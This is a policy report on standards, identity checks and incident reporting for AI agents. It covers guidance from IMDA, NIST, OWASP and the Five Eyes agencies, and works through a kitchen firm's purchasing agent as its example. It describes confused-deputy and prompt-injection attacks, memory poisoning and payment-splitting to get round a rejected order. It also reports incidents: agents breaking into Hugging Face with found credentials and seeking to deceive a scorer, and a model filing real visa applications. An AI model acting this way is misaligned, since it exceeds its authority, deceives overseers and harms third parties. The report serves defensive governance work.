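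IMDA acknowledges that testing is harder when agents belong to different organisations. The drug company MSD deals with this by default restrictions that let agents built into a vendor's software work only inside that vendor's own products. The kitchen firm could not do the same, because its agent has to contact suppliers' agents to be useful.

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them afterwards. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without any MCP servers. It is now extending them to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. The kitchen firm could let its agent compare prices for a month before connecting the payment tool.

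IMDA's advice on later changes is weaker because it gives refining a prompt as an example of a minor change that may need only a light review. Yet in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, rewording the standing instructions greatly changed how often agents made forbidden tool calls. The wordings they tested differed more than they would after a typical refinement, but a firm cannot tell in advance which sentence will affect an agent's behaviour. It should therefore rerun at least its most important tests after any change to the instructions.

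The framework's last part concerns users. Organisations should tell outsiders who deal with their agent that it is an agent, what it is authorised to do, and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who work with the agent need training in its common failures and enough practice that they can still do the job if it breaks down.

### NIST's initiative and its unfinished overlays

The United States wants industry to write the standards, with the government in a supporting role. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, dated 17 February 2026, divides the work into three "pillars":

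- standards that industry develops, and American leadership in international standards bodies
- open-source protocols for agents
- research on the security and identity of agents

The announcement was mainly a call for comments. NIST's request for information on agent security closed on 9 March, and the comment period for a paper on agent identity closed on 2 April. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, about what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) mentions finance as one of these sectors.

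*AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST's page for the programme, promises "voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standardization". The guidelines are therefore partly for the people who will write the standards, and the page doesn't explain how a firm should run an agent. Digital Policy Alert lists the initiative as "under deliberation" at its launch. NIST's October 2026 practices for incidents involving agents are more concrete.

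NIST is also preparing "control overlays", which would come closer to instructions for deployers. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a baseline such as SP 800-53. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which federal agencies already have to apply to their systems. One planned volume would cover both single agents and groups of agents. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, gives coding assistants as an example of single agents and describes the groups as agents that coordinate on complex workflows.

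That volume is the last of five in the publication plan. In a January outline, NIST (2026) expected to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027. It planned to have the first two drafts ready by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists neither draft, although NIST updated it on 20 October to give the project its new name. The newest technical document there is the January outline, which concerns predictive AI, and both agent overlays are still "proposed use cases". The project therefore seems to be behind schedule.

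The finished overlays may also leave out ordinary mistakes, because NIST says they will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If the purchasing agent pays a genuine bill twice, no attacker has broken in and no data has leaked, so a security overlay might not address the error.

### Advice from security specialists

On 10 December 2025, OWASP (2025) announced its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks and ways to reduce them. More than 100 people contributed over more than a year, and the reviewers included representatives of NIST and the European Commission. The risks include hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools and abusing its identity or privileges. People involved in the project also mention memory poisoning and failures that spread from one system to another. Shah, who writes for the security company Aikido, says in *OWASP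 Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* that the list is meant for agents that use tools and work in groups.

A developer can use OWASP's list as a set of questions, such as what would happen if somebody planted a false record in the agent's memory. Certifying an agent against the list would be harder, and OWASP describes it as a "starting point".

On 1 May 2026, the American civilian cyber-security agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly published more restrictive guidance (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. It also recommends considering other solutions for repetitive work, including eliminating processes that have little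 value.

One scenario in the guidance involves a purchasing agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems, and checks these permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through that tool gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them.

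The kitchen firm's €500 rule would limit the damage only if the payment tool enforced it separately from the agent. The firm should also check the agent's permissions each time the agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit an approval that was valid when the agent started but should since have lapsed.

They also name memory as a component that attackers can exploit, and describe a failure among several agents that begins without an attacker. In that scenario, agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some then produce false results, which others accept as true. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned live monitoring, action logs and ways to halt an agent.

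Singapore and the six agencies disagree about how much to entrust to an agent. One of IMDA's case studies describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to calculate and pay salaries. Payroll is hardly a low-risk or non-sensitive task, but Terminal 3 has reduced the risk by keeping salaries and account numbers in protected hardware that the agent cannot read. The hardware also blocks any transfer above a limit set before each run. IMDA is stricter about less secure products and advises against using an unmodified version of OpenClaw for financial transactions. The kitchen firm could defend its agent as low-risk if the payment tool capped the daily total and paid only approved suppliers.

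### General standards for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. It applies to AI systems in general, so a firm can use it for an agent. An outside auditor can certify the firm against it. A certificate would be evidence that the kitchen firm has a process for assessing its agent's risks, but it would not show that the payment tool blocks an unapproved payment of €501.

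European standards for the AI Act will have more legal weight, because once the EU has formally adopted them, a high-risk system that follows them will be presumed to meet the matching requirements. The gap on behavioural drift that Smith found in the drafts matters most for agents with persistent memory. The kitchen firm would need these standards only if it gave its agent a high-risk job.

The table covers the documents written specifically for agents, or with a part devoted to them.

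| Document | Date | Status | Audience | Tools | Memory | Groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 | December 2025 | Published | Builders and security teams | Yes | Poisoning | Cascading failures |
| IMDA's framework | January 2026; version 1.5 in May | Published; revisions expected | Organisations that deploy agents | In detail | Risks, but few controls | Risks, tests and some controls |
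| Guidance from six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate | May 2026 | Published | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Yes | As a target for attackers | Yes |
| NIST's agent initiative | February 2026 | Programme under way | Industry and standards bodies | Protocols and security research | Not mentioned at launch | Protocols and identity research |
| NIST's agent overlays | Concept paper in August 2025 | Planned; final version due in 2027 | Organisations securing AI systems | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Planned |

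### Are these standards premature?

Guidance on agents should be easy to change, because there are good reasons to think it is too early for fixed standards. The six agencies call the relevant standards immature, and IMDA says researchers are still studying how far groups of agents create new kinds of risk. IMDA calls its framework a "living document" for this reason, and had to revise it within four months. Some guidance is still needed now, because firms are already connecting agents to payment tools and the NIST overlays will not be final before 2027.

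Much of the advice also predates agents. Security engineers have long given programs only the access they need, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. Waiting makes more sense for detailed rules on memory or on agents with different owners, because there is less experience to draw on.

Frequent revision can also make contracts ambiguous. If a contract requires a vendor to follow "the Singapore framework", one party might take that to mean the January text and the other the June text, so the contract should name the version.

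### The influence of vendors

Companies that sell agents, or protection against them, had a large part in writing this guidance. IMDA thanks about 60 outside contributors, most of them companies, and eight government bodies. Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Tencent are on the list, but no trade union or consumer group is. In many of the case studies, companies describe their own products. Terminal 3, for example, claims that its design eliminates the risk of the agent leaking sensitive data, and the framework cites no outside test of this.

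The same is true of OWASP's list. Its co-lead Keren Katz works for the security company Tenable, and one endorser promotes its own product for governing agents in the endorsement OWASP published with the list. The consultancy Forrester had no part in writing the six agencies' guidance, but its *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* presents the company's own framework as the way to carry out that guidance.

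Vendors know how agents fail, and some of the advice goes against their interests. IMDA tells organisations to consider whether a job needs an agent. It also reports problems found in tests that Google ran with Singapore's government. In one, an agent helping citizens apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application did not need. Vendors' influence is more likely to show in what the guidance leaves out. No contributor represented people affected by another organisation's agent, such as a supplier's clerk who spends a morning dealing with a faulty purchasing agent.

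### Checking compliance, and the role of buyers

Some of IMDA's recommendations are hard to verify, such as making managers "meaningfully accountable". Many are also things to "consider", so a firm could consider one, reject it and still claim to follow the framework. Other recommendations are easy to check. An auditor can see whether an agent has write access to a database, or test whether a payment goes through when a request for approval is left unanswered.

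Buyers can make such recommendations binding by writing them into contracts. A government department or large company can refuse to buy an agent that fails its test, so a vendor that wants the sale has to comply even though no law requires it. If the vendor later breaks the term, the buyer can claim for breach of contract. Pillsbury expects NIST's agent standards to influence procurement requirements and the actions of supervisory authorities, but it made that forecast when the standards did not yet exist.

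How well procurement works depends on the wording of the contract. "The vendor shall follow industry best practice" gives a buyer little to enforce. If a clause says the agent must make no payment above €500 without a recorded approval, and must treat silence as refusal, the buyer can test that before signing. The kitchen firm could ask for such a clause from a company that sells finished purchasing agents, but it is too small to negotiate with the AI company that supplies its model, so it would have to rely on terms that larger customers demanded. Procurement also has no effect on a firm that builds an agent only for its own use.

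### Evidence that standards reduce harm

IMDA's case studies describe controls and sometimes report savings, but they do not compare incidents before and after an organisation adopted the framework, or between organisations that did and did not adopt it. Cyber Sierra, for instance, says its agent cut the time needed to answer a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, but it gives no error rate for the person or the agent. OWASP's announcement includes endorsements of its list but no figures on results.

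Some individual measures have better evidence. OpenAI's confirmation policy prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces, and one added line about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets in AISI's simulation. Both measures are prompt instructions, which IMDA considers less reliable than limits in software, so these simulations did not test the controls IMDA most recommends.

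A whole standard would be difficult to test fairly. Organisations that adopt one early are probably already more careful than others. A firm that starts to log its agent's actions will also find mistakes that it used to miss, so its recorded incidents could rise even if the agent is causing less harm. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by having firms adopt the same controls at different, randomly chosen times and counting errors in the same way throughout, for instance from suppliers' complaints and bank records.

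## How can an agent be identified and its authority checked?

IMDA advises organisations to tell outsiders what their agents are authorised to do. A supplier that reads such a statement in an email still has to decide whether to believe it. Before shipping €620 worth of hinges, the supplier would like to know which agent sent the order (identification), to have some proof of this (authentication), and to know whether the agent had permission to place it (authorisation).

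These questions hardly arise for a model, which has no account with a supplier and signs nothing. It returns text to whoever sent the prompt, and the AI company only needs to know which customer to bill. But an agent acts in other people's systems using somebody's credential, such as a password, key or digital token. The name of its model would not identify it, because two firms can build agents on the same weights and connect them to different bank accounts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), excludes from its project's scope systems that consist only of a language model and its training data.

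### One purchase, from delegation to log

Suppose the kitchen firm's office manager has a login for its account with a hinge supplier. The quickest way to let the agent place orders is to give it her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls this a common but bad pattern. The supplier's log would show that the manager ordered the hinges. If she later denied it, no one could tell from the log whether she or the agent had placed the order.

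A shared company account is not much better. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a procurement agent that runs on an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Within two weeks, the agent places orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details, and the firm has to reconstruct what happened from chat records and tool logs.

OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. With OAuth, a purchase could go like this:

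1. The firm's owner makes the manager responsible for buying fittings, and the supplier registers her as a buyer on the firm's account.
2. The firm's developer registers the agent with the supplier under its own identifier.
3. The manager logs in to the supplier's website herself and permits the agent to order up to €1,000 of goods a day.
4. The agent finds the hinges for €620. Its payment tool requires approval above €500, so the manager approves the order.
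5. The supplier's server issues the agent an access token, a piece of data that works only with this supplier and only for ten minutes.
6. The agent sends the order with the token. The supplier's software checks the token and accepts the order.

The supplier can now verify more than it could with a shared password, but not everything.

| What the supplier wants to know | Agent uses the manager's password | Agent has its own token |
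|---|---|---|
| Which account to charge | Yes | Yes |
| Whether software placed the order | No | Yes, unless somebody stole the token |
| Who gave the agent its authority | No | The manager, through her own login |
| Whether the order is within the agent's limit | No; only the account's general limit | Yes |
| Whether the manager approved this order | No | No, unless the firm sends proof |
| Whether she wanted 400 hinges | No | No |

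The firm's log should contain the manager's request and approval, the agent's identifier and version, the order and the payment. The supplier's log contains the agent's identifier, the manager's account and the same order number, so the two companies can match their records in a dispute. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports on a conference panel about who bears the loss when an agent buys something fraudulently online. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said legal protection currently comes from credit card regulations.

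The token's short life also limits how long a thief could use it. Many developers instead give agents a static key that works until someone cancels it, and often store it unprotected in a settings file. If the purchasing agent uses one ten-minute token in each of 2,000 sessions a year, valid tokens exist for at most 333 hours, or about 4% of the year, while a stolen static key could work all year. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires whoever presents a token to prove that they hold a matching secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. Neither measure stops a prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to steal a token if the agent will use its own on the attacker's behalf.

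### NIST's ten tenets

NIST's concept paper drew about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Ryan Galluzzo, one of its co-authors. On 27 October 2026 NIST published ten principles based partly on those comments, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The table groups the principles by purpose, following the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and applies them to the kitchen firm.

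| Purpose | What the tenets call for | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Each agent has an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for | It has its own identifier, not the manager's login |
| Traceable delegation | A reviewer can trace the agent back to whoever launched it | Each order leads back to the manager |
| Least and temporary access | Access is minimal, expires and can be withdrawn | Ten-minute tokens, each for one supplier |
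| Human approval | People become involved when the stakes rise | The manager approves payments above €500 |
| Policy kept apart from the agent's decisions | What the agent may do does not depend on what it decides to try | The payment tool enforces the limit, whatever the model outputs |
| Tamper-evident records | The agent cannot alter the record of its actions, and any tampering leaves traces | The log is on a server where the agent has no right to edit or delete |

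The tenets are meant to work together. To stop a "confused deputy" attack like the one in the six agencies' purchasing scenario, an organisation needs traceable delegation, minimal access and fixed access rules outside the model. NIST considers guardrails alone "insufficient".

Human approval is the hardest purpose to fulfil well because people tire of repeated requests, a problem IMDA also warns about. NIST likens this to an attack on login systems in which criminals send a user so many authentication requests that the user eventually approves one. One alternative is to approve a "flight plan" for a whole job. The manager could approve a list of suppliers and a maximum price before the agent starts, then review further requests only if the agent needs to depart from the plan.

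NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. According to its August post, engineers are still working on ways to pass authority along a chain of agents so that it shrinks at each step. This would matter if the supplier's sales agent hired a courier's agent. Work on credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user is also at an early stage.

Trade between companies could be another gap. The concept paper concentrated on agents inside an organisation, where one owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and left outside agents from untrusted sources for later. NIST has since added consumer uses, but a supplier that receives orders from hundreds of unfamiliar purchasing agents still has to deal with outside agents of this kind.

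NIST plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example implementations. Galluzzo says most people NIST heard from would rather adapt existing identity standards than replace them. Adapting them seems sensible for the hinge order, since the supplier may already use OAuth for its human customers.

### What MCP and A2A establish

MCP connects an agent to its tools and relies on OAuth and the related standard OpenID Connect for delegation and authentication. A payment tool's server can therefore check whether a token is valid and what it permits. However, the 2025 versions of the MCP specification made authorisation optional, so an agent can connect through MCP without the server checking a credential.

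SANS, a security training organisation, points out that even when a server requires a token, MCP does not address how a firm stores, renews or cancels its credentials, or which policy it applies before issuing them to an agent. Any connection whose credential is too broad could allow a confused deputy attack. MCP also has a feature called elicitation, through which software can ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that the software might ask for the user's password, which would let the agent impersonate her. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

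A2A connects agents to other agents. Each agent that accepts requests publishes a file called an Agent Card (unrelated to the inventories in the AI Agent Index), which lists its name, provider, skills, web address and accepted methods of authentication. The provider can sign the card, so the kitchen firm could check that the supplier's card is genuine and unaltered. But a fraudster can also sign a card for a fake hinge company, so a signature doesn't prove that the contents are true.

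The caller must authenticate using one of the methods listed on the card, but A2A leaves it to the companies to obtain the credentials and decide what each caller may do. The supplier could learn through A2A that the caller holds a valid credential from the kitchen firm, but the protocol has no built-in way to establish that the office manager wanted these hinges or that the agent may spend €620.

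### How signed web requests work

Many agents use ordinary websites that support neither protocol. A browser or agent normally introduces itself to a website with a line of text naming the software, and any program can copy that line. RFC 9421, a 2024 specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a more reliable method based on digital signatures. The purchasing agent could use it as follows:

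1. The firm's developer creates a pair of matching keys. He keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one, perhaps on the firm's website.
2. When the agent sends an order, the scaffold selects the parts of the request to sign. These might be the supplier's address, the time and a digest, which is a short code calculated from the text of the order.
3. The scaffold arranges these parts in a fixed format and uses the private key to calculate a signature from them.
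4. It sends the order with two extra fields. One lists the signed parts and identifies the key, and the other contains the signature.
5. The supplier's server rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key.

If somebody changes 400 hinges to 4,000 in transit, the digest no longer matches and the check fails. This protection works only if the digest is among the signed parts, and RFC 9421 lets each application choose what to sign. An attacker could also copy a signed order and resend it, so the supplier should reject old requests and ones it has already received. The scaffold should sign requests without putting the private key in the prompt, where an injected instruction might get the model to reveal it.

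A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those parts of the request. RFC 9421 does not cover how the supplier finds out whose key it is or what the key's owner has authorised. If an AI company signs for all its customers' agents with one key, a website can tell that the request came from that company's product but not which customer is buying.

Of the 30 agents in the Index, which Staufer and colleagues compiled from public information, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven had stable published identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves like ordinary browsers. Most did not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they were AI. These figures describe the end of 2025, so signing may be more common now.

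Websites give agents a reason to conceal that they are automated. In comments to NIST, reproduced in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions note that bot-detection systems mainly block automation and cannot recognise when an agent has a customer's permission. A purchasing agent may therefore be blocked for identifying itself when it could have got in by imitating a browser. Signatures that identify agents will not be widely adopted unless websites treat agents that use them better than those that don't.

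### Agent IDs and authenticated delegation

Researchers had proposed broader identity systems before NIST published its tenets. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving individual instances of an AI system their own identifiers. An instance is one running copy, such as the kitchen firm's purchasing agent. Other parties could use the identifier to look up information about that copy, including past incidents. A supplier could also block one faulty agent without blocking every agent built on the same model.

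In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues include these IDs in "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents that influence how they deal with the world. This infrastructure would link actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and correct harmful actions. For example, a supplier might check an agent's certification before accepting an order, and use a standard procedure to reverse the order if something went wrong.

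South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, go into more detail on permission. They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens:

- a token that identifies the user
- a token that identifies the agent and describes its properties
- a delegation token in which the user authorises that agent, within stated limits

South and colleagues also want software to translate instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules that a person can inspect. "Buy hinges from our usual suppliers" might become a list of five companies, one product category and a maximum price. The translation could be wrong, but the manager could read the rules and might notice a mistake, such as a company that shouldn't be on the list.

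These papers offer designs and arguments, but no trials showing that IDs or delegation tokens reduce harm. They also leave open the practical question of what an identifier refers to. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, set out to extend its framework of identity risks to agents but decided that agents needed a separate one. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* explains that agents can exist for seconds, be copied at scale and leave working credentials behind after their owner retires them. Kantara also describes "identity drift", where an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same. If the kitchen firm replaced the model and added three tools, a certificate attached to the old identifier could be badly out of date. The identifier should therefore lead to a version record, and a certificate should cover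 only the versions that somebody assessed.

### Privacy

A permanent identifier would let suppliers combine what they know about a customer. They could learn that the kitchen firm asks four competitors for quotes, or always accepts the second offer, and set their prices accordingly. The risk is greater for private individuals, because the identifier could link a medical appointment to a grocery order made by the same agent. Some proposals would collect even more personal data. At the conference on agent identity, Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove recommended tying accounts to a biometric.

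An agent can be traceable without showing everyone the same identifier. It could use a different one with each supplier, and the firm could keep the record that connects them to the manager. A court or auditor could still ask for that record. This would keep suppliers from combining their records by matching identifiers, but it would not make the firm anonymous, because a supplier needs to know whom to bill and, under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent should disclose whom it acts for.

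### Gatekeeping

Anyone can create a pair of keys, but each website decides which keys to accept. If large platforms accept only agents from well-known companies, the kitchen firm's home-made agent could lose access even though it signs every request correctly. A platform that sells its own shopping agent would have a reason to reject competing agents.

The firm could register its key separately with each supplier, which is manageable for five suppliers but not for a whole market. Forty kitchen firms and 50 suppliers would need 2,000 registrations. With a shared registry, each company would register once, for a total of 90. Because this is much easier, companies will probably want one, and whoever runs it would have power over all of them. Published admission rules, a right of appeal and a choice between several registries would reduce this power. The signature standard doesn't require any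 of these, so lawmakers or large buyers would have to insist on them.

### Harm by a correctly identified agent

A reader commenting on NIST's August post objects that permissions limit an agent's reach but not what it does within that reach. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, similarly says that an agent can prove it has a valid login when nobody has verified what it intends to do with it. His company sells identity checks, but he is right. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used working credentials they had found, so a check of the credential alone would have let them in.

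The objection is stronger against identification than against limits on access. An identifier mostly helps after the harm, when somebody needs to find the agent's owner or cancel its credentials, while a narrow permission can prevent the harm. If the purchasing agent pays a settled €340 bill again, it may present a valid token both times, and the logs will correctly record who paid twice. A token that works only once, for one invoice number, would block the second payment if the software issuing the tokens keeps a list of invoices the firm has already paid.

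## Who must report when an agent causes an incident?

Laws that require reports of AI incidents apply mainly to developers of very large models and providers of high-risk systems, and they generally cover only serious harm. If a kitchen firm's AI purchasing agent pays a €340 bill twice, the firm doesn't have to tell any authority. It can ask the supplier for a refund, and the company that trained the model may never hear of the mistake.

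### The legal duties

California and New York require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Illinois uses an identical definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
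- A catastrophic risk, in the acts' sense of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU AI Act's term "serious incident" is broader. It includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

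The table's California row follows AGORA's copy of SB 53, and its New York row follows the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the RAISE Act.

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Does smaller-scale harm by a deployed agent count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | One injury is enough if loss of control caused it; an ordinary financial loss is not |
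| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, as in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act, GPAI models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, if the harm is serious and involves the model |
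| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 2 to 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Yes, if the harm is serious |

The state acts do not define "loss of control", and their provision on deception covers only deception of the developer. It would not apply if an agent hid a payment from the kitchen firm's manager, who is a user.

New York's short deadline differs markedly from California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In both states, a report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. In New York, a large frontier developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty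 clause does not mention them. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in both states, although officials don't have to review those reports.

In the EU, the deadline for reporting an incident involving a high-risk system depends on the harm. It ranges from two to 15 days, according to Jones Walker (2025), with the shortest deadline for cases such as disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement included draft guidance and a reporting template. After the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office also has a role in receiving these reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

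This reporting duty, in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems that lawmakers had provisionally agreed to delay. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new start dates for those duties, so incident reporting probably starts on one of those dates too.

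Deployers of high-risk systems must report too. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The kitchen firm would have this duty if it bought an agent to rank job applicants.

The GDPR contains the reporting duty most likely to affect the purchasing agent. If the agent emails customers' details to a stranger, the firm must generally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. This duty applies whether a prompt injection or the agent's own mistake caused the leak.

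### A break-in that may not count

California's act was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. It injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so only the provision on deception could apply.

In July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues have since found that agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer, which makes deception easier to establish. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that deliberately elicit deception probably doesn't apply. It would still be hard to show that the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

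Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can answer such questions without the facts a report is supposed to provide. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety measures. They also want regulators to have the power to investigate and to adjust the reporting criteria over time. If OpenAI did file a report in California, the public might not know, because the state exempts these reports from its public-records law.

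### Control incidents and near-misses

Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing US federal definitions of a security incident do not suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The purchasing agent, for example, has permission to pay bills, so it could make a harmful payment without a break-in.

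Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published new definitions on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the actions count even if they affect no one outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

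The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions. If the manager rejects a €900 order and the agent buys the same goods with two payments of €450, that would probably be a control incident. If the agent tried to pay the €900 anyway and the payment tool blocked it, that might be a near-miss. Paying a bill twice is harder to classify, because the agent may have misread an invoice without breaching a limit. There is also no agreed measure of "significant", because the agencies have left severity scores for future work.

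"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a line planted on a supplier's website causes the agent to pay a fraudster, the agencies treat the payment as instructed and do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. They reason that a control incident originates in an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. Some events are both, such as an uninstructed agent breaking into another company's system.

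Prompt injections are worth counting separately. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an attack and an agent's own breach of its limits can produce similar headlines although the events are very different. The remedies also differ, because blocking a malicious website would not stop an agent that splits payments on its own initiative.

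Parnes (2026) criticises the exclusion in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The exclusion creates a practical problem because a firm may not know for weeks whether an injection caused a payment. To find out, it would have to search everything the agent had read, including old entries in its memory. The firm could also be tempted to blame an unidentified attacker. It would be safer to record the event immediately and classify it once the cause is clear.

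The definition works better for groups of agents. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading requests from other agents. Those requests came from neither OpenAI nor an adversary, so the attack would still count as a control incident.

### The October reporting steps

All ten practices in the October document are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although they "may also apply to deployers". CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A purchasing agent built on a publicly available model is therefore a marginal case.

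Seven of the practices concern preventing incidents, detecting them, stopping them and restarting safely. The other three cover reporting, and lawyers at Epstein Becker Green summarise them in the National Law Review. An organisation that followed them would take these steps:

1. Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams.
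2. Make any reports the law requires, for example to CISA or the police.
3. Voluntarily send information on control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI at NIST and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, not just describe which system it compromised.
4. Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The agencies also recommend checking key facts with people and with models from a different family than the one involved. This would have improved the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved.

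The lawyers expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Even without a new law, a court deciding a negligence claim could compare what the company did with what three government agencies had recommended.

### The White House's demand for disclosure

In early October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, and when the copy failed to load, the model looked for the real one. The department said it had processed none of the applications and that its systems were never compromised.

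According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding that developers immediately disclose any such incident and repair the damage. At its first formal meeting later that month, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a reporting process. The three agencies published their practices the next day.

The task force's demand is broader than the October definition because it includes hacks and jailbreaks. But "immediately" is not a specific deadline, and federal measures on AI were still voluntary in November, as Tam explained. A company that delays might damage its relations with the government, but it is hard to say which law it would break.

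A federal reporting standard could replace part of the state duties. California and New York allow officials to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The October practices probably wouldn't qualify, because they make AI-specific reports voluntary. Michael's process might qualify, depending on its design.

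NIST also intends to revise SP 800-61, its incident response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That part could cover a duplicate payment even if no attacker was involved and the agent stayed within its limits.

### Delays in 2026

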